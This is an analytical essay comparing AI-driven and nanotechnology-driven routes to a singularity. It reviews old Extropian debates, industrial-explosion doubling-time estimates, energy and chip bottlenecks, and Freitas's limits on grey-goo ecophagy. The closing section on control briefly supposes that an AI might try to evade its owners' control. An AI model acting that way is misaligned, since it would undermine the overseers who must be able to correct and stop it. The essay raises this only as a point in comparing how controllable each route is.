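The difficulty of programming suggests how large the design problem could be. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, observed that programmers control every bit in a computer and can copy a program for almost nothing, yet it takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. He found Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* suitably cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers know that such failures are rare.

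People built an enormous software industry in a few decades without advanced AI, though, and cheap fabrication might attract designers just as quickly. Fabulich's "gradually" could therefore still mean very fast change by historical standards. But human designers could not keep shortening doubling times for long.

### What free machinery would be worth

Hanson agreed with Fabulich and tried to put a number on the effect. Hanson (2000), in *Re: No nanotech before AI*, treated nanotechnology as physical capital for manufacturing, meaning the machines and buildings in which people make things. Manufacturing was about 17 per cent of the American economy. All capital other than people's skills earned about 30 per cent of income, and physical capital earned perhaps 20 per cent. If manufacturing resembles the rest of the economy, its physical capital receives

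0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034,

or roughly 3.5 per cent of income. If nanotechnology suddenly made all of that capital free, the country would gain about as much as it does from one ordinary year of economic growth.

Hanson thought that cheaper labour in manufacturing would matter more, and that cheaper labour in every industry would be "a huge deal". His figures allow a comparison. If something that costs a share s of income becomes free, the same income buys 1/(1 − s) times as much. The last column assumes growth of 3.5 per cent a year.

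| What becomes free | Share of income | Gain | Equivalent in ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capital in manufacturing | 3.4% | 3.5% | 1 year |
| Everything in manufacturing, including labour | 17% | 20% | 5 years |
| Labour in every industry | 70% | 233% | 35 years |

In a reply that Hanson quotes, Clark objected that manufacturing was too narrow. He argued that nanotechnology would also absorb farming, since food is just another product, as well as construction and most transport, since people could make things where they needed them. Plumbers and mechanics would lose their work too, because people could replace broken objects instead of repairing them.

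Hanson answered that Clark was imagining a kind of Santa Claus, a "Nanotechnology" that cooked meals from atoms, built bridges and gave haircuts. Hanson's own "nanotech" was a set of atomically precise factories that people would have to work out how to use. When Clark insisted that a machine able to copy itself would change everything, Hanson granted that a factory might largely reproduce itself and make simple computers and machine tools, but said this was still only "nanotech".

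The length of Clark's list matters less than whether the machines replace workers. Suppose his additions raise the affected part of the economy from 17 to 40 per cent. Free machinery would then save 8 per cent of income, worth between two and three years of growth. If the labour were free as well, the saving would be 40 per cent, worth about 15 years. In plumbing, for example, pipes are already cheap, and most of the bill pays for a person to find the leak, open the wall and fit the new pipe. That person would still be needed if a nanofactory made the pipe.

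Hanson's calculation does leave out two things. One is that manufacturers would use more machinery if it cost less. Economists often allow for this by making output proportional to

K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where K is the amount of machinery and L stands for everything else, mainly labour. If machines copied themselves until there were a thousand times as many, and L stayed the same, manufacturing output would rise by a factor of 1000^0.2, or about four. Spread over an economy in which people spend 17 per cent of their income on manufactured goods, this would raise real income by about 26 per cent. That is nearly seven years' growth instead of one, but it is still not a singularity. After the first thousandfold increase there would be plenty of machines and too few people to use them.

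The other omission is new products. Freitas and Merkle point out that people understand the value of things they can already make much better than the value of things they can't. Anyone who had judged the importance of computers in 1945 by what the world then spent on calculation would have been badly wrong. Chris Phoenix's *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003) made a similar objection to the view that nanotechnology would bring only gradual change, arguing that technologies improve at different speeds and that computers improved after the transistor in a way they never could have with vacuum tubes.

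Even the transistor did not speed up the whole economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson noted that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology changed it much. He argued that a large jump in growth would have to come from something that replaced or greatly improved human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

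Recent growth theory supports Hanson about labour but is more favourable to the bottom-up route than he was. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. In the formula, if machines also did the work in L, a shortage of workers would not limit output, so doubling the number of machines could double output. The bottom-up route can therefore bring very fast growth without AI that improves itself, but only if the machines can do nearly everything that workers do.

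### Five steps to a nanofactory

Hanson came back to the subject for a workshop in December 2003. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, left the technical dispute to others and asked what would follow economically from five assumptions, each added to the ones before:

1. **Atomic precision.** Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This brings new products, such as smaller computers and sensors, but no general upheaval.
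2. **General plants.** Factories that can make many kinds of product replace most specialised ones, as general-purpose computers replaced most special-purpose signal processors. Products become more varied and change faster.
3. **Local production.** Small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing. Transport and production labour almost disappear as costs.
4. **Over-capacity.** The plants become so cheap and fast that they stand idle most of the time, like home computers. The main cost of most goods is now designing, marketing and regulating them, as it is for software and music.
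5. **Self-reproduction.** A plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Whoever achieves this first might gain a large and sudden advantage.

Atomic precision does not automatically lead to the later steps. A general plant has to beat specialised ones that use less time, energy and material. Local production needs almost complete automation, including the diagnosis and repair of faults, because few households would have an engineer on hand. Hanson had made the same point in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He argued that a factory able to turn any design into a working production process, with its own quality control and error recovery, would need far more advanced AI than anyone then had. He also put manufacturing capital at about 5 per cent of the economy.

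His fifth step partly counts against Fabulich's argument. Self-reproduction could come before the other changes and cause them, because a plant that copies itself quickly becomes cheap and plentiful. Hanson thought such a plant would be very hard to design, but one successful design would be enough to reach over-capacity. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive ordinary production had been just before. How suddenly it arrived would depend on the copying time, the lead over rivals and whether anyone had already designed products for the new plants to make, since even a million nanofactories would be of little use to a country without designs.

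### Would fabrication lead to AI?

People might not need to supply all those designs if cheap fabrication soon gave them AI. Yudkowsky (2000) described how this might happen. He expected early nanotechnology to be only partly automatic, with teams of engineers painstakingly assembling anything more complicated than plain diamond. Hanson said this view was already popular among nanotechnology people at the US National Science Foundation. Yudkowsky expected atomically precise materials to start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and fall in price about tenfold a year. At that rate, a material that started at a million dollars a gram would take nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram. In the meantime, it would be too expensive for anything except computers.

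Those computers could let researchers create AI by brute force, using enormous amounts of computation to make up for not understanding intelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to a book by Bostrom, summarises the general principle that the more hardware people have, the less they need to understand to build machine intelligence. Eight years after the Extropians debate, Yudkowsky still expected somebody to use nanocomputers this way and create an AI that did not share human values.

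In a reply the same day, Bradbury argued that nanocomputers would not be worth millions of dollars a gram, because anyone could get the same computing capacity from a large number of ordinary computers. Nanocomputer makers could never charge much more than those ordinary computers would cost. His point was about prices, but if ordinary computers can do the same job, AI doesn't need nanocomputers.

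In the 2020s, AI became good enough to speed up AI research without molecular manufacturing. Developers trained large neural networks on thousands of chips at once, and those chips were made by photolithography, which does not place individual atoms. In 2008 a commenter on *Total Nano Domination* had predicted that processors would keep improving whether or not molecular manufacturing ever arrived, and said that software was the real obstacle.

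Yudkowsky was right about brute force, though. Developers built capable systems by using fairly general learning methods with more and more computation, without first working out a complete theory of intelligence. He was wrong only about where the computation would have to come from. If atomically precise computers had appeared in 2005, AI might well have followed sooner, so the argument may describe a possible history, but it no longer shows that the top-down route needs the bottom-up one to begin.

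Fabulich had argued for another dependence, that people would need nanotechnology to scan a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. This route to machine intelligence, called uploading, would therefore also have to wait. Hanson disagreed because one successful scan could produce any number of valuable copies, so it would be worth spending billions of dollars to scan a single brain with cruder tools. Geneticists had also read the human genome without advanced nanotechnology. Nobody has uploaded a person, so Hanson's point remains untested, but AI developers have avoided the problem by building systems without scanning brains.

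A top-down singularity does not need nanocomputers to start, but better fabrication could greatly speed it up by providing them. Drexler's target for a nanocomputer was 10^16 instructions per second per watt. The H100, one of the most widely used AI chips of the mid-2020s, performs about 10^12 arithmetic operations per second per watt. The two units are not quite the same, but the difference is roughly ten thousandfold. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky imagined uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times human speed on such machines, so that a year of thought would take less than an hour. On slow computers, the same researchers might run at a hundredth of human speed and be of little use.

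AI does need ordinary fabrication. Yudkowsky wrote that a government in 1950 could not have taken over the world with a single modern computer, because it would have had no chip factories to make more. A nanofactory sent back to 1950 with a library of designs would be more dangerous because it could make its own successors. In Restrepo's (2025) model of an economy where AI can do all valuable work, growth comes from expanding the supply of computing power, which someone or something has to manufacture.

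Software can improve for a while on a fixed stock of chips, as the model of r showed. Once those improvements run out, the speed of the top-down route depends on how quickly factories can make chips, power stations and robots. People and existing factories can make them at first. To grow much faster than today's industry, the AI will need machines that make more machines.

### Has AI unblocked fabrication?

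Drexler now puts AI first. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that the path he described in 1981, from designed proteins to molecular machinery, is finally open. Protein design proved possible but very difficult, and progress was disappointing for 40 years. Then AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and other AI models that generate new proteins removed the obstacle. The chain of developments from there to a nanofactory "remains long", he writes, and includes several generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine how fast the work goes.

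He is the best-known advocate of atomically precise manufacturing, yet he plays down its importance more than most of his critics do. He writes that AI is "pivotal" and physical technologies are "secondary". He thinks AI-driven robotics, ordinary factories and automated research would affect the world in broadly the same way as nanotechnology, which therefore matters less than it might seem. If he is right, the top-down route does not need atomically precise manufacturing either.

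The evidence from proteins is strong, but proteins were an unusually favourable case for AI in two ways. First, laboratories had spent decades determining protein structures and had put well over 100,000 of them in a public archive that AlphaFold could learn from. Second, living cells already make proteins, so AI could solve the design problem without anyone having to invent a new way to manufacture them. To test a new design, a researcher can order a piece of DNA, put it into bacteria and have the protein within weeks.

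Neither advantage exists for diamond machine parts. Researchers have published only a handful of experiments in which a microscope tip placed atoms by mechanical force, far too few to train an AI on. Simulations could supply some of the missing data, but only experiments can show which simulations to trust. An AI could design many diamond gears quickly, but no laboratory could make them.

The speedup from AI would depend on how much of the remaining development time goes into design. Suppose each new generation of machinery takes five years, and reaching a nanofactory takes four generations.

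| Time per generation | With human designers | If AI makes design instant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of design, 2 of building and testing | 20 years in all | 8 years in all |
| 4½ years of design, ½ of building and testing | 20 years in all | 2 years in all |

Drexler's claim that AI will set the pace fits the second row better than the first. He may be right about protein machines, because each test is quick. The diamond experiments look more like the first row or worse, because researchers never reached the stage of testing a design. Jones doubts that AI would help even with design. Even if AI also sped up building and testing, each generation of tools would still have to exist before it could make the next.

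A related problem is that manual work in ordinary construction and manufacturing is hard to automate. Clark (2000), in *Mundane jobs*, recalled that people in 1960 had expected a robot janitor long before a computer that could beat any human at chess. Chess and higher mathematics turned out to be easier for computers than manual dexterity, pattern recognition and common sense. AI has since become very good at recognising patterns and gained much more common sense, but it has improved more slowly at manual work than at work on a screen. If that continues, AI could be designing whole factories while people still do manual jobs such as installing the pipes.

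Fabulich had a superhuman AI in mind, but a collection of specialised programs like AlphaFold might be enough to design a nanofactory, with people running the laboratories. Fabrication would then need AI but not the top-down route. That outcome is becoming less likely, because general-purpose AI is already speeding up AI research and nobody has built a molecular factory.

### Four possibilities

In the table, one route needs the other if, without it, its growth would stall or stay at the speed of human work. The best-supported claim is that fabrication needs AI, at least specialised AI. AI has shown that it can start improving itself without any new method of fabrication, which counts against the third possibility as an account of how a singularity begins. The fourth possibility best describes a later stage, because software on a fixed number of chips cannot improve forever.

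| Possibility | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Neither needs the other | Cells copy themselves without intelligence, and AI is speeding up AI research on ordinary chips. In 1999 Clark thought either technology could start a singularity. | Copying does not produce new designs, so a replicator's growth would not keep accelerating. |
| Fabrication needs AI, but AI does not need new fabrication | Hanson calculated that free manufacturing capital is worth only about a year's growth. Drexler credits AI with removing the obstacle in protein design. | Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth. People could also supply designs, though slowly. |
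| AI needs new fabrication, but fabrication does not need AI | Yudkowsky expected nanocomputers to make brute-force AI possible, and they could still make existing AI thousands of times faster. | Developers built the AI of the 2020s with conventionally made chips, as Bradbury's argument implied they could. |
| Each needs the other | In Restrepo's model, growth after full automation depends on making more computing power. New machines, in turn, need designs and control. | People and existing factories can supply the AI for its first years, so the two need not start together. |

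## How fast each route would go

Once machines can do all the work in factories, in mines and on building sites, they can build more machines without more human workers. The resulting rapid growth in physical production is called an industrial explosion. Its speed depends on how long production takes to double the first time and on whether later doublings take less time.

### Copying and improving

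Factories that copy a fixed design grow only exponentially, however fast they work, because each doubling takes the same time. If a stock of machines grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in about 0.69/g years.

Growth is faster than exponential if g rises as the stock grows, which requires better designs or production methods. Suppose g doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling takes a year.

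| Doublings of the stock | Time each one takes | Size at the end | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 1 year | 8 | 3 |
| 4th to 6th | 6 months | 64 | 4.5 |
| 7th to 9th | 3 months | 512 | 5.25 |
| 10th to 12th | 6.5 weeks | 4,096 | 5.63 |
| 28th to 30th | 17 hours | about a billion | 5.99 |

Each set of three doublings takes half as long as the previous set, so the total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, which never exceeds six. If g rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total is 4.8 years, the same as for software with a returns parameter r of 1.5.

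A physical limit would stop the doublings from getting faster before the end of the series. If no doubling could take less than six and a half weeks, the stock would grow a billionfold in 7.9 years instead of six. With no improvement in design, it would take 30 years. The speed limit makes little difference to the date because the first few doublings take most of the time.

### Three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages, starting from a world in which AI can do people's mental work but there are few robots.

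At first, AI directs human workers. It could watch each worker through a phone camera, give advice in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down.

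The doubling of the workforce is the most doubtful factor. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and expected many office workers to prefer unemployment to a factory job. Without the doubling, the gain is sixfold. Either way, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

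The feedback starts when robots replace the workers and build more robots. No robot has to copy itself, as long as the factories and mines together can make everything they contain. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building because they work faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, this stage is atomically precise manufacturing. If that proves impossible, growth will have to continue with larger machines.

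### The first robot doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming present-day machinery and plenty of AI to control it.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, factories would take about two years (5.4/2.6) to produce their own value. Better control by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. After allowing for the time needed to build complex factories, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a year or less.

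The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and skilled control by AI doubles that, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it earns that back in five months.

However, the $100,000 figure holds only if the maker can use existing factories and spread their cost over about ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the maker would need new factories and would have to recover their cost within a year. After correcting for this, and for cheaper engineering and management, Davidson and Hadshar again get about a year.

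The two answers agree partly because both rely on rough adjustments. The note's main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high. The comparison of factories with their output also leaves out the power stations and mines that supply the factories, which need a lot of equipment for each dollar they earn.

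### Experience curves

An experience curve shows how the cost of a product falls as people make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar use these curves to estimate how quickly robots would improve. They reason that if robots cost half as much to make, the same factories could make twice as many and the growth rate would double.

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
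| Robots (an investment firm's estimate) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |

They expect the figure for robots to be between one and five. If the first doubling took a year, the whole series would then fit within two to ten years.

A reader questioned the figure of 0.2 for chips, since their cost usually falls by 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling of production, so halving it takes two or three doublings. But the 0.2, like the 3 for the whole economy, counts doublings of research spending rather than production. Davidson and Hadshar justify using the 0.2 and the 3 by assuming that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. That is reasonable if AI does the research, but nobody could double the number of human engineers every year. On a bottom-up route without AI researchers, robots would improve more slowly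 than those two figures imply.

Extending the curves very far gives strange results. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion, which leaves room for 30 doublings. Over those doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days if costs halve every five doublings, or to a few hours if they halve every three. If costs halve at every doubling, it would fall to less than a second, which no factory could achieve.

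Part of the problem is that the calculation starts from a new product. The number of humanoid robots can double many times before they are common, but industry has already made so much steel, concrete and so many electric motors that cumulative production of these doubles slowly. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If we instead count doublings of industry as a whole over that range, and assume costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to between 2.5 and 5 weeks.

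### The von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. It accounts for the suppliers that the simpler estimates leave out.

Suppose machine makers need $1 of equipment to produce $1 of machinery a year, and the power stations that supply their electricity contain another $0.60 of equipment. Each dollar of yearly output then requires $1.60 of equipment, so the stock of equipment can grow at a rate of 1/1.6, or 0.625 a year, and double in 13 months. Counting only the machine makers' equipment would give a rate of 1 a year and a doubling time of 8 months.

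A real economy has hundreds of industries that use one another's products. Let x be a list of their outputs. Growth at a steady rate g requires

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D gives the equipment it must replace because of wear, and B gives the equipment it must own. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which some mix of outputs exactly satisfies the equation, with every industry growing equally fast. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy does.

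*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates this rate for the United States. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. His figures come from the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. The technical series behind the article uses 398 industries and adds two more, robots and computing, to replace the workers.

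A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour, would earn back its cost in six weeks. Computing costs even less per worker on Binder's central assumption, although estimates of how much computation matches a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. In his central case, with factories working as hard as they could in a national emergency, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in 10.6 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept their present hours, the economy would double in just over two years.

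| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.788 | 10.6 months |
| With costlier mining and construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| With people also consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |
| With production methods chosen for cheap robot labour | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

Construction lags slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. If equipment can make k times its own value in a year, but new equipment starts work only after a lag of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies g = k × e^(−gτ). The table shows the resulting doubling times.

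| k | No lag | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 months | 3.7 months | 10.4 months |
| 8 | 1.0 month | 2.4 months | 8.1 months |

With a long lag, even doubling the productivity of the equipment shortens the doubling time by only about a fifth. Growth in Binder's central case is slow enough that lags have a limited effect. He assumes average lags of six months for buildings and one month for other equipment. This is optimistic by present standards, since most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

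**Energy.** Producing the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one.

**Consumption.** People will want to consume some of the output. If the economy reinvested half of it, both the economy and the supply of consumer goods would double every 20 months.

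The machines do all the routine work, including management, but nobody has to invent anything after the robots exist. Binder's rate is therefore a useful estimate for the bottom-up route. That route could begin at about this speed with human designs, but this would still be ordinary exponential growth.

### Cheaper machines and older methods

Binder later considered how fast the economy could grow if manufacturers changed their methods without inventing new ones. They could do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. That change alone would give a doubling time of about nine and a half months, and he is more confident of this saving than of the others. AI could also bring average plants closer to the best ones. Engineers could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage when the economy doubles every year.

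The remaining change is to use more labour and less machinery. For 70 years American manufacturers have replaced expensive workers with equipment. This raised both output per worker and the equipment needed for each ton of steel, and the country's von Neumann rate, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. When robots make labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery.

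Combining such changes gives the estimate of four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the original figure because an AI model supplied many of the guesses about how far engineers could simplify each kind of equipment, and because products from 1947 are often hard to compare with their modern equivalents.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy could not immediately grow at the von Neumann rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder modelled the transition with a simplified table of 71 industries, keeping consumption at or above its present level. He measured progress by energy production, which every industry needs and which is slow to expand.

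Energy production takes more than two years to double even if people reinvest as much as possible. With half of output reinvested and a construction lag of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Starting small would delay growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1 per cent.

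These times are measured from the arrival of AI and robots that can do all the work. Robots may already be common by then, which would shorten the transition, but investors may be slow to respond. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the short run, because robot makers would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

### How short could a doubling get?

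Davidson and Hadshar base their limit of days or weeks on animals. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a population can double in about a day. Rats are stronger and more capable, and their population takes about six weeks to double. Bacteria can double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria are too simple to build a modern economy.

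Some readers objected that evolution did not necessarily produce the fastest possible replicator, just as it did not make the cheetah as fast as a machine could be. That is a good reason not to treat the fruit fly's rate of reproduction as an upper limit. But the fruit fly doesn't show that industry could grow that fast, because flies eat food made by other organisms and do not have to smelt metal.

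Energy sets a firmer limit. A power system cannot double before it has produced roughly the energy needed to build a second one. If it takes a time P to produce the energy used to build it, its growth rate cannot exceed 1/P, so its doubling time cannot be less than 0.69P. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder calculates that present-day solar panels would limit an electrified economy's growth rate to 0.48 a year, or a doubling every 17 months.

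Solar panels could generate the energy used to make them much sooner if they did not have to last 25 years. Binder describes a plastic solar film, less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, that would last a year. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line included, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories that make the system and the delays in moving materials, the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month. The design depends on solar cells and battery catalysts that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale. He developed it with the help of an AI model.

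This limit would also apply to Drexler's nanofactory, which is supposed to copy itself in an hour. Binder's lightest design has no batteries or power lines and generates the energy used to make it in 1.7 days, so it would need at least about 1.2 days to double. If making it took only the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the figure would be about seven hours. Nanofactories could double every hour while they drew on existing power stations, but they would soon need more power than those stations could supply. After that, the need for new panels would slow their growth, unless they could make much thinner ones.

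Binder's limit is for energy alone. He thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might hold growth back more, because their supply chains are longer.

### What might slow it down

**Chips.** Readers of Binder's series suspected that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Chip factories take years to build, and the most advanced ones all buy their lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. ASML could not meet demand during the Covid boom. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, reports that ASML's chief executive promised in April to avoid holding back the industry again. According to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter, the company plans to raise its production capacity for the main types of machine by about 30 per cent in 2027. At that pace, capacity would double every 2.6 years.

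Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long delays by starting more factories at once. ASML also makes its plans as a company that employs people and risks having idle factories after a boom, so those plans do not show how fast robots could expand the same production. But Binder conceded that his tables might hide a slow supplier inside a larger industry. If such a supplier limited the supply of the best chips, robots could use older kinds, which are easier to make. His calculation with tenfold costs suggests that growth would then be slower but still very fast.

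**Demand.** Even if the economy doubled every month, there would be obvious buyers for the output of the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Most of the output would also be machinery for further growth, which companies and governments would buy to avoid falling behind their rivals. After several more doublings, continued growth would depend on arms races or enormous projects, which are possible, but the input-output tables give no reason to expect them.

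**Work that machines cannot do.** If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or about four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes the workers can learn the remaining task, which is more plausible for fitting pipes than for repairing lithography machines.

**Regulation.** Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. He discussed why this competition makes restraint unstable in a podcast interview with Forethought. But governments could have a large effect without banning anything. If a factory has to wait two years for permits after its owners buy the machinery, the lag is two years longer. Binder's estimate of four to eight months excludes regulatory delays.

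Grilo (2026), in a comment introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but thinks the analysis provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is a fair reading. The tables show that shortages of labour, metal or factory space need not prevent yearly doubling once machines can do all the work, but they contain no evidence about when machines will be able to do it or whether people will allow it.

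### Software against factories

Improving AI software involves much shorter lags than building factories with robots. Forethought estimated in 2025 that training a leading model took about three months, while a new chip design took many months to reach production and a new chip factory took years to build. If k is 4, a three-month lag allows a doubling every 3.7 months and a two-year lag allows one every 10.4 months. A company can also run millions of copies of a model as soon as it has trained it, whereas building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

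Software was already improving faster than robot technology before AI did much of the research. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, and guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double.

But software is less certain to accelerate. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 80 per cent for chip production and 90 per cent for all the loops together. These are rough guesses that ignore regulation and war, but the difference makes sense. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, without any new ideas, so almost any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Software on a fixed number of chips improves only through new ideas, which get harder to find.

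The next table compares the time for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. It assumes that AI researchers would need two months for their first doubling of software efficiency.

| What doubles | First doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, r = 1.2 | 2 months | 13 months |
| Software efficiency, r = 0.7, no new chips | 2 months | 9 years |
| Robots, fixed design | 1 year | 10 years |
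| Robots, growth rate doubling every three doublings | 1 year | 5.4 years |

The table compares only pace, because a thousand times as many robots would have different effects from software that is a thousand times as efficient. With r at its middle estimate of 1.2, software is several times faster, almost entirely because it starts faster. If its first doubling also took a year, ten doublings would take 6.3 years, longer than the improving robots would take.

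Fabrication could therefore be the faster loop if r is below 1 and the supply of chips stays fixed. Software would improve quickly at first and then slow down, while the robots kept accelerating. In practice the robots would also build chip factories, which would speed up software progress again.

Much smaller machines could also make fabrication faster than software. An Autofac that doubled in five weeks without importing its electronics, or a nanofactory that doubled in a day or two, would multiply faster than companies could train new models. Several readers of Davidson and Hadshar thought a superintelligent AI might develop nanotechnology directly and have little use for large robots. That route would still be top-down, despite the faster fabrication, because AI would have improved itself first.

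Finally, people might build the hardware in advance. Another reader observed that human-level AI could make Tesla's existing cars fully autonomous at once, because they lack only intelligence. If factories were already full of capable but badly controlled robots when such an AI arrived, a software update could put them all to work within days. The first few robot doublings, which are the slowest when growth accelerates, would already be complete.

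## Which route is easier to control

Fabrication is probably easier to control than AI, as long as the self-copying machines need parts, power or instructions from people. Unlike these machines, an AI might try to evade its owners' control. Fabrication would lose much of this advantage if the machines could get materials and power from their surroundings, or if they copied themselves faster than anyone could respond.

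A technology can be easy to control in one way and hard in another, so it helps to ask five questions about each route:

1. Can outsiders see it happening?
2. Does it depend on scarce inputs that someone could withhold?
3. How many groups can do it?
4. Can people stop it once it has begun?
5. Does the technology itself pursue aims?

### Grey goo and its limits

The oldest fear about self-copying machines is that they might escape and multiply in the wild. According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson was perhaps one of the first scientists to raise it, in a 1972 lecture. Drexler made the idea, known as "grey goo", famous in *Engines of Creation*, where he warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days.

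In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast self-copying machines could use up their raw material. He focused mainly on machines that consume living things instead of rock. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon and also contains fuel, while the Earth's crust is only 0.03 per cent carbon and has very little usable energy. The simplest such machine might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants would use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

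Distance and a shortage of sulphur would slow the machines down. They would need about a month to spread around the world on the wind from one place, although a deliberate release in many places would shorten this. Existing designs contain far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

The firmest limit is heat. Freitas expects the machines to release about 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram they process, and the world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so he puts the heat from the last and largest doubling at about 5 × 10^23 joules. Warming the Earth by 4°C increases the heat it radiates by only about 10^16 watts. At that rate the Earth would need 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months, to lose the heat, and faster machines would warm it by more than 4°C.

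| Heat released per kilogram | Last doubling, with 4°C of warming | With 19°C of warming | With water boiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

At 100 MJ per kilogram, satellites could detect the heat long before the machines finished. If the machines kept the warming to 19°C, heat would begin to slow them when they had converted only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the remaining doublings would take about seven months. They could escape notice by working very slowly, but then plants would grow back. Freitas estimates that they would have to destroy between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter each year to outpace the regrowth.

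His reassurance depends on the machines wasting energy. The bottom row of the table uses a figure that Drexler thought possible in theory, which leaves hours instead of months, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Even after a very long evolution, plants use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they capture, and a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably not be among the most efficient.

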